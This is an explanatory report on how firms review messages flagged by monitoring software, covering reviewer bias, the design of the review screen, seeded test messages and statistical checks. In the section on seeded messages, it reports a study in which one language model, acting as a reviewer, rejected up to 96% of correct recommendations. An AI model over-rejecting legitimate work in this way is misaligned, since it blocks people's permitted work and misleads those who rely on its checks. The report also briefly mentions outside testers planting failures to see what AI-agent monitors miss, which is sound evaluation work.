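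The only experiment with professional reviewers of flagged messages concerned speed. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. Moderators saw some posts alone, some with the rule the post supposedly broke, and some with the offending words marked and labelled, for example as the target of an insult. The rule on its own made no difference, and 12% of the moderators said they ignored it. Marking and labelling the words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual time, with no significant change in accuracy.

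Saving 1.34 seconds per flag would save the reviewer at the invented brokerage less than two hours a month. Nine in ten posts in the experiment broke the rules, and people had marked the posts because the best available software was not accurate enough. Moderators stayed accurate on the few posts with wrong marks, but the experiment can't show how they would behave if nearly every mark were wrong.

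Showing reviewers the AI's verdict seems to do more harm than showing them the evidence behind it. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had online workers check whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. A second AI had researched each sentence, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The results are for the 280 sentences the second AI was least sure about.

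| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without help |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than without help |

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The fuller displays helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong, so they brought no reliable gain overall. For message review, this suggests showing the text of the rule and the relevant correspondence, but not the AI's verdict and score, such as "violation, 0.93".

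The wording of the flag matters too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline and decided whether to send medical help or the police. Some saw AI output worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it worded as a flag for risk of violence.

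One version of the AI suggested calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men. When it gave instructions, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men. There was no such gap when it used flags instead, or when people decided without AI. A drawback of flags was that people without clinical training paid little attention to them even when they came from the fair version, though clinicians followed those to some extent. A firm whose software labels messages "Threat" or "Violation" could change the label to "Possible threat, please check" at almost no cost.

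### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers know that the software flagged every message in their queue, but the firm can hide the score, the reason for the flag and the highlighting until they have recorded an initial judgment. Psychologists call measures like this cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several of them, and *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions they reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do.

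Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with advice from an AI. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy demanding mental work. Reviewing a possible threat in a chat is more like judging a patient's risk of violence than like most laboratory tasks, so a firm should not rely on this step alone.

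People who decide first can still give way to a recommendation they see later. *Stuck on Suggestions* found this among pathologists, who had made their own estimates two weeks earlier. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation, were reminded of their answer, and could then keep or change it. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. Training may not explain the whole gap, because cadets also differ from the public in other ways.

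A verdict can also change how much evidence people require without changing how often they are right. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some got a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, some explored the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation, and some had no AI. The three groups were about equally accurate overall, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to answer yes. Those who only explored the evidence needed about as much as people without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at distinguishing sets with the theme from sets without it, but their standard of evidence was no more stable.

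When reviewers apply a lower standard for upholding flags, they wrongly uphold more of them and miss fewer problems. That could help where reviewers have become too reluctant to uphold flags because violations are rare, but it is a poor way to correct their reluctance, since the shift in standard depends on what the software suggests.

Working without a recommendation takes longer. People who explored the evidence averaged 48.5 seconds, compared with 28.9 for those who only got a recommendation. If reading at the invented brokerage slowed by the same proportion, the lexicon's queue would take about 280 hours a month instead of 167. Firms should therefore save the first-view step for messages that need judgement.

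Reviewers may also resent the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Low satisfaction scores are therefore a bad reason to drop the step. A better reason would be that reviewers record their first views two seconds after opening a long email, which shows that they treat the step as a formality.

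Microsoft's standard screen gives reviewers two pieces of information before they read a flagged message. A yellow banner above the message shows the condition that triggered the flag, at least for Microsoft's own classifiers, and a column in the queue shows whether each message's sentiment is rated positive, negative or neutral. Both help reviewers find urgent messages.

### Arguing both sides

A reviewer could also see the best case for upholding the flag next to the best case for clearing it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with 192 people who answered hard questions on law, medicine and an invented language. Participants gave their own answer first, then questioned a language model they knew was usually right. Half also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it.

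The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants who read them were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not and 75% for the model alone. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, but people's stated confidence then matched their accuracy less closely across the study. A £6 bonus for good questioning made no difference, just as a bonus had not helped in *Bias in the Loop*.

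Jain and colleagues also tried giving people opposing arguments. People then did about as well as they did without help, whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored both sides.

This method may be somewhat more useful in message review than these results suggest, because the software is wrong about most flags and the arguments helped most when the machine was wrong. But two essays are too much to read about something as trivial as a footer. A shorter version is one question on the form for borderline messages, "What would make this harmless?", or, for a reviewer about to clear one, "What would make this a breach?" Nobody seems to have tested this version on messages.

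### Warnings, training and practice

Warnings about AI error take little effort and help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic errors. Students who learned that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than students who learned that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. A general warning about AI errors and biases also helped. Even with the warning, people with AI help made more mistakes than people who worked alone.

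Participants in Jain and colleagues' experiment relied too much on the AI's verdict even after reading several warnings that its output could be misleading. Everyone with AI help saw the warnings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warnings helped.

A firm can show reviewers how often its flags are wrong, for example "988 of the last 1,000 flags from this list were harmless". With a lexicon this could backfire, because reviewers who hear that almost every flag is harmless may stop reading. *Automation bias in the AI Act* suggests that overcorrection, where people discount a machine too much, may fit the purpose of human oversight better than undercorrection. That is right for an employee under suspicion but not for Dana's customer, who needs someone to take the flag seriously. The warning should therefore cover both kinds of error and include a real violation that reviewers cleared.

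The order of training examples may also matter. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. New reviewers should see the monitoring system's failures early, although Vicente and Matute caution that a bad first impression can put people off a useful tool.

The aids that help reviewers change as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of workers, now more experienced, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations that had helped before no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with verdict and confidence score lowered accuracy. A screen that helps a new reviewer may therefore make the same person less accurate a year later.

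Long experience with faulty software can also lead people to adopt its errors. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute's earlier study, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after it stopped advising them. A reviewer who has used one lexicon for years may likewise have come to rely on its trigger words to recognize a violation. One sign of this would be experienced reviewers clearing any message that lacks a familiar trigger word.

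### Recording the decision

Reviewers need guidance on what counts as a violation, whichever buttons the review screen gives them. Customer service staff at Tradier Brokerage were supposed to identify written complaints and pass them on, but their training and procedures did not reasonably explain how to recognize one. The firm reported fewer than twenty complaints to FINRA and left out hundreds. Two or three real examples each of violations and non-violations would probably teach reviewers more than a longer definition.

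Reviewers need only three outcomes to choose from at first: clear, uphold, and "can't tell". Microsoft's equivalent tags are "Compliant", "Noncompliant" and "Questionable", and a firm can add up to ten of its own per policy. A reviewer who is reluctant to uphold a doubtful flag can choose "can't tell" instead of clearing the message. If nobody ever uses that option, reviewers are probably guessing on the doubtful messages.

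The effort each outcome requires should not influence the reviewer's decision. A reviewer should be able to clear an obvious false alarm with one click on a standard reason, such as "email footer". Choosing "can't tell" should also take one click, and the next reviewer can write the explanation. A reviewer who upholds a flag, or clears one after opening the wider conversation, should explain the decision in a sentence or two.

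In Microsoft's product, the comment on a tag is optional and a reviewer can resolve a message without classifying it, so the firm has to require reasons through its own rules. The reason also needs to mention the context, because the software does not keep the surrounding chat messages with a resolved message. Otherwise, if a reviewer clears an apparent threat because the previous message shows it was a joke, the record will contain the threat but not the previous message.

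When a reviewer resolves a flagged message, the product by default also resolves its matches under other policies, even those outside the reviewer's remit. This saves time, but a personnel officer who resolves an email flagged for rudeness could also resolve it for the colleague who checks promises to customers. Firms with specialised reviewers should consider turning the setting off.

A second reviewer is most useful for upheld flags, because there are few of them and a mistake can lead to someone losing their job. At the hypothetical brokerage, the first reviewer upholds 147 flags, of which 48 are real problems and 99 are false. Suppose a second person judges these flags independently with the same error rates, and a third decides the cases where the two disagree. The firm would then uphold about 46 real problems and 4 false flags, and the extra reviews would take less than nine hours a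 month.

Real reviewers make similar mistakes, so a majority vote of three would improve accuracy less than if their mistakes were independent. All three will misread a sarcastic remark that looks like a threat out of context if none of them opens the conversation. Still, in the first round of Jain and colleagues' experiment, majority votes raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, with an average of five to six people voting on each sentence. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict, because the firm may then get the same judgement twice.

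It makes sense to limit how long a serious message waits for review, but not how long the reviewer spends reading it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a countdown made pathologists' errors worse. Possible threats of violence should go to a person who can act the same day.

Reviewers also need a way to escalate a message without going through its author. If the flagged message came from the head of compliance, the reviewer should be able to send it to the legal department or the board. Microsoft's escalation button offers only the reviewers listed in the policy, so the firm has to add someone from one of those groups in advance. Someone must then act on the escalated messages. MCAP had identified concerns about its former principal by May 2019 but assigned nobody to supervise that person until January 2023.

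Very few escalations can be a warning sign. Canaccord Genuity had a high volume of risky trades in low-priced shares, but its trading compliance group escalated only two potentially suspicious cases in 2017, one in 2018 and four in 2019. The group's unread reports contributed to the firm's $20 million fine. One of its compliance officers later falsified evidence that staff had reviewed trading reports and gave it to FINRA. The software should therefore record who opened each message and when, and reviewers should not be able to edit those records.

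### What happens to the employee

An upheld flag should open an inquiry, not settle it. The person who decides on discipline needs the message, its context and the reviewer's reasons, because "the system detected harassment" is a much stronger statement than "two reviewers think this may be harassment". Adam and colleagues' finding about instructions and flags probably applies here, since a manager who receives a verdict has less reason to re-examine the message.

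Microsoft's product makes it easy to skip this stage. The "Notify" button sends the author a template warning and resolves the issue at the same time. The product also has a template for automatically notifying the author's manager. This may be fine for a first swear word in a team chat, but not for anything that could affect someone's job, because the author is warned before anyone has heard their side, and any reply then looks like an appeal against a closed case.

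The author should normally see the message with the surrounding conversation, learn that software flagged it, and have a chance to explain before anyone decides. Uber lost in Amsterdam partly because it could not show that anyone had spoken to its drivers. The firm sometimes has good reason to delay this conversation, for example to secure the records first if it suspects insider dealing, or to speak to the recipient first if a message may be a threat.

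Correcting the record is harder than reversing the decision. Microsoft's product lets a reviewer reopen a resolved message, but it also shows how many past policy matches a person has and what actions followed. The next reviewer may read these as a history of misconduct. If a flag proves false, the firm should mark it as false everywhere the information went, including the personnel file and any software that learns from past decisions.

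The firm also has to decide how long to keep the copies. Microsoft's default is one year, with options from one month to seven years. A short period suits private messages that turned out to be harmless. When a flag is upheld, the firm needs to keep the message for at least as long as the employee or a regulator can challenge the decision, so a single period will not suit both.

### One message, reviewed twice

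Viktor leads a warehouse team, and Lena's fixed-term contract ends in September. He writes to her in a chat: "It would be a pity if your contract didn't come up for renewal." A language model flags the sentence as a possible threat.

In the bad review, the flag goes to Viktor's own manager, who already finds him abrasive. The screen shows Viktor's name, the highlighted sentence and the label "Threat, 0.91". After fifteen seconds, the manager upholds the flag and clicks "Notify". Viktor receives a standard email about the harassment policy, and the case closes. The log contains a name and a time. Nobody has spoken to Lena. If the sentence was a threat, she now works for a team leader who has received a warning because of her. If it was not, Viktor has a false entry in his record, which a manager may find when choosing whom to promote.

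In the good review, the message goes to a compliance officer who has no connection to the warehouse. The screen shows the sentence and the words "team leader to team member", but no score. The officer chooses "can't tell" and opens the previous five messages. Lena had written that she still hadn't heard from the personnel department about September, and then that she couldn't work on Saturday. Viktor's sentence could be sympathy about the contract or a response to her refusal.

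The software now shows that it flagged the sentence because it follows a refusal to work. The officer notices that this explanation leaves out the first half of Lena's message, records both readings and passes the case on. A second reviewer, who has not seen the officer's notes, also concludes that the text alone isn't enough to tell which reading is right.

A personnel officer then talks to Lena in private and asks how things are going with her team leader. Lena says Viktor has been trying to get her contract extended. Someone whose job depends on a team leader may not feel free to complain about him, so the officer also checks the department's mailbox. It contains two requests from Viktor to renew the contract, both sent before the flagged message.

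The officer clears the flag, notes the two requests as the reason, and has the flag removed from Viktor's count of policy matches. Viktor hears that software flagged the message, that people read the conversation around it, and that the matter is closed. Without those two requests, he would have had a chance to explain the sentence before anyone decided what it meant.

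## Testing whether the review works

Viktor's two requests to the personnel department showed that the flag on his message was wrong. Reviewers rarely find such clear evidence, so a firm doesn't normally know how many of its reviewers' decisions are mistaken. It has figures such as the number of flags closed, the average time to close one, and the clearance rate, which is the share of flags that reviewers clear.

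Either careful or careless review can produce a 99% clearance rate. If a poor lexicon raises 5,000 flags and only 50 are right, careful reviewers will uphold those 50 and clear 99%. If a good classifier raises 500 flags and 60 are right, careless reviewers who uphold only 5 will also clear 99%, including at least 55 real problems.

In December 2018 FINRA fined the brokerage Raymond James $2 million for failings over nine years, during which millions of emails escaped meaningful review. The firm had not periodically tested whether its keyword lexicon worked, and had concentrated on reducing false positives rather than checking that the system caught problems. According to Behavox, it added and removed keywords only to cut false flags. Where branch managers reviewed emails by hand, the representatives chose which emails the managers saw. Raymond James neither admitted nor denied the findings,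 but agreed to search its old emails for violations. Its lexicon was poorly suited to detecting emails about borrowing money from customers, and a few dozen test emails on that subject would probably have exposed the gap within a month.

### Seeded messages

To seed a queue, the firm adds harmful and harmless test messages with the same kind of flag as the rest. Two or three people who know the rule should agree on the right answer for each message beforehand and drop any they can't agree on. Each seed needs an invented sender and a plausible conversation around it, and the firm must delete the seed before it reaches anyone's record. The firm can tell reviewers that it seeds the queue, but not which messages are seeds.

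If reviewers uphold 40 of 50 harmful seeds, the rate is 80%, but with only 50 seeds luck plays a large part. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a percentage, gives a 95% range of about 67% to 89%:

range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.8, n is 50 and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. For the whole range to be above 80%, reviewers would need to uphold 46 of the 50 seeds. Narrowing the range to roughly five points either side takes about 250 seeds.

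The harmless seeds matter as much as the harmful ones, because a reviewer who upholds every flag scores 100% on the harmful ones. Language models acting as second reviewers can come close to finding fault with everything. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error, sometimes with an account of the steps behind the recommendation. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the account. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. That share barely changed for two Claude models from Anthropic. All five models would have looked nearly perfect on a test with only planted errors.

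Measuring a low rate of wrongly upheld flags takes many more seeds. If reviewers uphold 1 of 50 harmless seeds, the range for the true rate is 0.4% to 10.5%. At the invented brokerage, whose lexicon raises 4,940 false flags a month, that means between about 17 and 520 wrongly upheld flags a month. If they uphold 10 of 500, the range is 1.1% to 3.6%. The firm can get the extra 450 messages by reusing old flags that several people have agreed were false and giving them to reviewers who haven't seen them.

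Some of the harmless test messages planted in the queue should carry a misleading label. In its audit guidance *Human review*, the British data protection regulator (ICO) suggests "mystery shopping" exercises in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. For messages, this could mean showing half the reviewers a harmless email labelled "Threat, 0.93" and the other half the same email without the label. If reviewers who see the label uphold the flag much more often, they are following the label.

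Testers tend to write seeded messages that are too easy to catch. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI systems with 100 errors planted in psychology papers. The first set was so basic that the models immediately got top scores, and making the errors hard enough required deleting information from the papers as well as inserting mistakes. Leaving out information would make seeded messages harder to catch too. For example, an email that recommends a risky investment without the required warning is a harder test than one that promises to double the customer's money.

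Seeding the reviewers' queue also doesn't test whether the software misses harmful messages. To test that, the firm has to send test messages through its ordinary mail system. If the lexicon flags 30 of 50 harmful test emails and reviewers uphold 24 of those 30, the reviewers score 80% but the firm has caught only 48%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes the same end-to-end measure for the leading AI developers, whose staff check flags on the behaviour of the companies' own AI agents. Outside testers have already planted failures to see what the automated monitors miss, but nobody has published such a test of the staff who review the flags.

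### What airports have learned from test images

For decades, airport X-ray machines have inserted stored images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of real bags, then shown security officers whether they caught them. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, this lets officers see threats more often, gives them feedback, and measures their performance.

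There is fair evidence that airport screeners detect threats better when threats are more frequent. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues showed screeners five sets of bags, of which only the fourth contained many threats. The screeners did better on that set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the last set, when threats were rare again.

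It is less certain how long the benefit of such a burst lasts. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite research in which it wore off within a few dozen images. In their own laboratory experiments, volunteers looked for simulated tumours. Some images went to two people, while others went to one person whose queue contained many extra targets. In the more realistic experiment, the extra targets led people to catch more tumours but also to raise more false alarms, and people became no better at telling tumours from harmless spots.

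Seeding therefore affects the reviewer behavior it measures. Fifty harmful seeds a month would raise the share of real problems in the brokerage's lexicon queue from 1.2% to about 2.2%. If that makes reviewers more willing to uphold flags, the firm benefits while seeding continues, but it can't assume that the measured rate held before seeding began or will hold after it ends.

Unrealistic test images are a bigger problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 officers to rate 600 images from their own airport, and the officers judged 34% of them unrealistic. Some showed a bomb at an odd angle, others a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had placed it in a bag. Officers at the airport caught 88% of test images, and the researchers conclude that this probably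 overstates how many real threats they would catch. The catch rate is still useful for comparing officers, since those who catch more test images also do better in certification exams. In message review, a test message would be similarly unrealistic if it contained an open threat from a sender with no job title and no earlier messages.

Reliable scores for individual reviewers require a lot of data. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) tested whether officers who did well on even days also did well on odd days. For 333 officers who saw easy images, the correlation was only 0.33 after seven months, where 1 would mean that both scores ranked the officers identically. Nearly all of these officers caught nearly every image, so the remaining differences were mostly chance. For 74 officers who saw harder images, the correlation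 was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. A firm should therefore be slow to discipline a reviewer over one month's results on seeded messages.

A firm can run tests and still learn little from them, as the experience of the TSA, the US airport security agency, shows. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit for the US Congress, found that airports had not sent in complete test-image results in any year from 2009 to 2014, and that the TSA had not analysed nationally the results it had. In a separate programme, testers carried forbidden items through checkpoints. The TSA decided that the recorded pass rates were probably too high and hired a contractor to run independent tests. A compliance department that writes its own seeds and reports its own score has an incentive to make the seeds easy, so internal audit or an outsider should choose them.

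### Skill and readiness to uphold

Reviewers can catch more seeds because they are better at recognising violations, or because they uphold more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two. It treats each message as producing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer, who upholds the flag when the suspicion passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how far apart harmful and harmless messages lie on this scale. The criterion, written c, measures where the reviewer puts the threshold. Benk and Miller give the formulas:

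d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of harmful messages the reviewer upholds, and F is the share of harmless ones. Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 2% becomes −2.05. The reviewer is reluctant to uphold flags if c is positive and upholds them readily if it is negative. The table gives invented results for three reviewers and shows how each would handle the lexicon's 60 correct flags and 4,940 false ones.

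| Reviewer | Harmful seeds upheld | Harmless seeds upheld | d′ | c | Real problems upheld | False flags upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 0.6 | 48 | 99 |
| Tom | 95% | 10.5% | 2.9 | −0.2 | 57 | 519 |
| Ruth | 80% | 10.5% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 48 | 519 |

Tom is no more skilled than Priya at telling the messages apart but needs less evidence to call one harmful, and Ruth is less skilled than both. These differences can't be seen from harmful seeds alone, on which Tom scores highest and Priya and Ruth score the same. Real reviewers also differ in how much evidence they need. In Hofer and Schwaninger's larger group, officers' alarm rates on bags without a test image ranged from 0% to 19%.

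If a reviewer upholds all 50 harmful seeds, Z(H) is infinite. Caruso and colleagues use a standard correction that replaces 100% with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of harmful seeds, which gives 99% here. With 50 seeds of each kind, Priya's d′ of 2.9 is uncertain by almost a point either way, too much to distinguish her reliably from Ruth. The formulas also assume that suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold when most harmless messages are footers and a few are bitter jokes.

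### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person judges the same flags without seeing the first decisions. Unlike seeding, this uses the firm's real messages. Instead of rereading all 5,000 flags, the second person can review the 147 that the first reviewer upheld and a random 500 of the 4,853 cleared ones, shuffled together, which takes about 22 hours. Each cleared message in the sample then counts as 9.7 messages. If the second person upholds 40 of the 147 and 11 of the 500, the totals for the whole queue are roughly as follows.

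| | Second upholds | Second clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First upholds | 40 | 107 | 147 |
| First clears | 107 | 4,746 | 4,853 |
| Total | 147 | 4,853 | 5,000 |

They agree on 4,786 of 5,000 flags, or 95.7%. But two people who each upheld 147 flags at random would agree on 94.3%. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

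kappa = (95.7 − 94.3) / (100 − 94.3) = 0.25

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa in the table is only 0.25, even though both reviewers are as good as Priya and make their mistakes independently. If the same two people reviewed the classifier's 500 flags, of which 60 are right, kappa would be about 0.64, because real problems are more common among those flags. A firm should therefore compare kappa only between queues with a similar share of real problems, and should never set one pass mark for every policy.

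A firm learns more from the disagreements than from the coefficient, but someone has to settle them. Of the 11 cleared messages whose flags the second person upholds, only about one is a real problem that the first reviewer missed. The rest are the second person's mistakes, so a third reader or a full inquiry must decide each case.

Agreement between two reviewers also can't reveal errors that both make. In visual search, two people tend to miss the same targets, according to research that Chen and Howe cite.

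### A random sample of unflagged messages

Seeds and second readings test the reviewers. To estimate how many problems never reach them, the firm can have someone read a random sample of unflagged messages. Suppose the brokerage reads 3,000, which takes 100 hours, and finds no violations. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, since at that rate the chance of finding none would be (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Dividing three by the sample size gives this upper limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

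A clean sample of 3,000 messages suggests only that the problem rate is below about 0.1%, which is nearly 1,000 of the brokerage's 995,000 unflagged messages. The true number of problems in the example is 40. At that number, a sample of 3,000 would contain none about nine times in ten, so a clean result was likely whatever the quality of the lexicon. Showing that there were no more than 40 would take a clean sample of about 75,000 messages, or some 2,500 hours of reading. Finding a single problem in the sample of 3,000 would lead to an overestimate, because one in 3,000 scales up to more than 330 across all the unflagged messages.

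The calculation also assumes that the reader catches every problem. If the reader catches only 80%, the upper limit rises from about 1,000 to about 1,240. Sampling more heavily from messages that a model scores as risky, as Pinterest does with its posts, gives a better estimate in the same number of hours.

Random sampling is a poor way to confirm that a system works well, but it can reveal a very bad one. If a faulty setting left a branch unscanned and 1% of its messages broke a rule, 300 messages drawn from that branch would contain at least one violation about 95% of the time. It therefore makes sense to sample by branch, language and type of message, as well as from all messages together.

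### Time, reversals and reasons

The fourth test uses records the firm already has or can easily keep. The ICO's guidance recommends logging reviewers' decisions, including when they override the system and what they considered. If the log shows that reviewers closed 5,000 flags in 40 hours, they averaged about 29 seconds on each. That may be enough if most of the flags were triggered by email footers, so it is better to look only at long emails. Most adults need well over a minute to read 400 words. If reviewers cleared 60 of 200 emails of that length within ten seconds each, they did not read those 60 in full.

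Faster reviews can also be a sign that reviewers have become reluctant to escalate messages. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, report that when targets are rare, people answer "nothing there" faster and look at fewer objects before answering. If reviewers spend steadily less time on each message they clear, and the kind of message hasn't changed, that is a reason to seed the queue with test messages.

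The reversal rate, the share of decisions that someone later changes, can make the review look more accurate than it is. The blind second reviewer cleared 107 of the brokerage's 147 upheld flags, or 73%. If the inquiries that follow those flags reversed only 15, or 10%, the gap would suggest that the people running the inquiries mostly accept the reviewer's decisions. Reversals also reveal little about wrongly cleared messages, because nobody appeals against a clearance. The firm should also count decisions by sender, which would have exposed the Chicago supervisors who cleared all 130 flags on one representative.

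Someone can test the written reasons by taking 50 of them and counting how many mention a fact from the message. "The loss he offers to cover is a lunch bill" would count, but "Reviewed, no issue" would not, because it could be attached to any email.

All these records measure activity, and reviewers can change their activity without judging any better. Once they know the firm times them, they can leave a message open while they do something else, and they can have a chatbot write a specific reason for a decision they didn't think about. The records are most useful for deciding where to focus the other tests. Collecting them is also a way of monitoring the reviewers, who are employees too, so a German firm would need its works council's agreement first.

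### After a bad result

The firm should set its pass marks before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. Its next step depends on which result is bad.

A reviewer with low sensitivity, such as Ruth, needs retraining on the kinds of message they misjudged. The firm can only provide this if it has labelled its seeds by type, for example slang, sarcasm or a promise buried in a long email. The TSA concluded in 2017 that its test images helped to keep officers alert but were little use for designing training, because the machines inserted them at random. Under EU rules, airport officers who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The same rule would suit message reviewers if there were enough seeds to make the score reliable.

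Reviewers with good sensitivity but a high criterion need an instruction to pass on doubtful messages, and perhaps a short practice set with many real violations, more than they need training in the rules. Feedback after every message can make them more reluctant to pass messages on, so a monthly summary is better. Caruso and colleagues found that summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect on the criterion, though this evidence comes from a single publication.

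If Priya upheld flags as readily as Tom does, she would catch 9 more real problems in the lexicon's queue but wrongly uphold 420 more flags. In the classifier's queue, she would catch the same 9 and wrongly uphold about 37 more. The brokerage should therefore remove false flags from the queue before it asks reviewers to be less cautious.

Cutting volume is also the remedy when reviewers have the skill but not the time. To test whether they lack time, the firm can halve some reviewers' queues for a few months, leave the others' unchanged, and plant comparable test messages in both. If only the reviewers with shorter queues improve, the workload was the problem. If test emails sent through the mail system never reach the queue, no change to the reviewers will help, and the firm has to lower the software's threshold or rewrite its lexicon.

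The firm should stop using the system, at least for the affected policy, if trained reviewers with enough time uphold flags on harmless messages about as often as flags on harmful ones. Their decisions are then no better than chance, and disciplining staff on that basis is indefensible. This is most likely for vague policies, such as those on politeness. For a high-risk system, the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires may also lead to suspension. A bank with a legal duty to check messages needs a fallback in place before it stops using the system.

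A bad result also casts doubt on past decisions. The ICO recommends having a process to re-review or overturn them, for instance after discovering "one rogue human reviewer". The firm should start with the flags that this reviewer upheld, because there are few of them and someone may have lost a promotion or a job over a false one. There are far more cleared flags, and among those it can begin with the senders whom the reviewer cleared most often.
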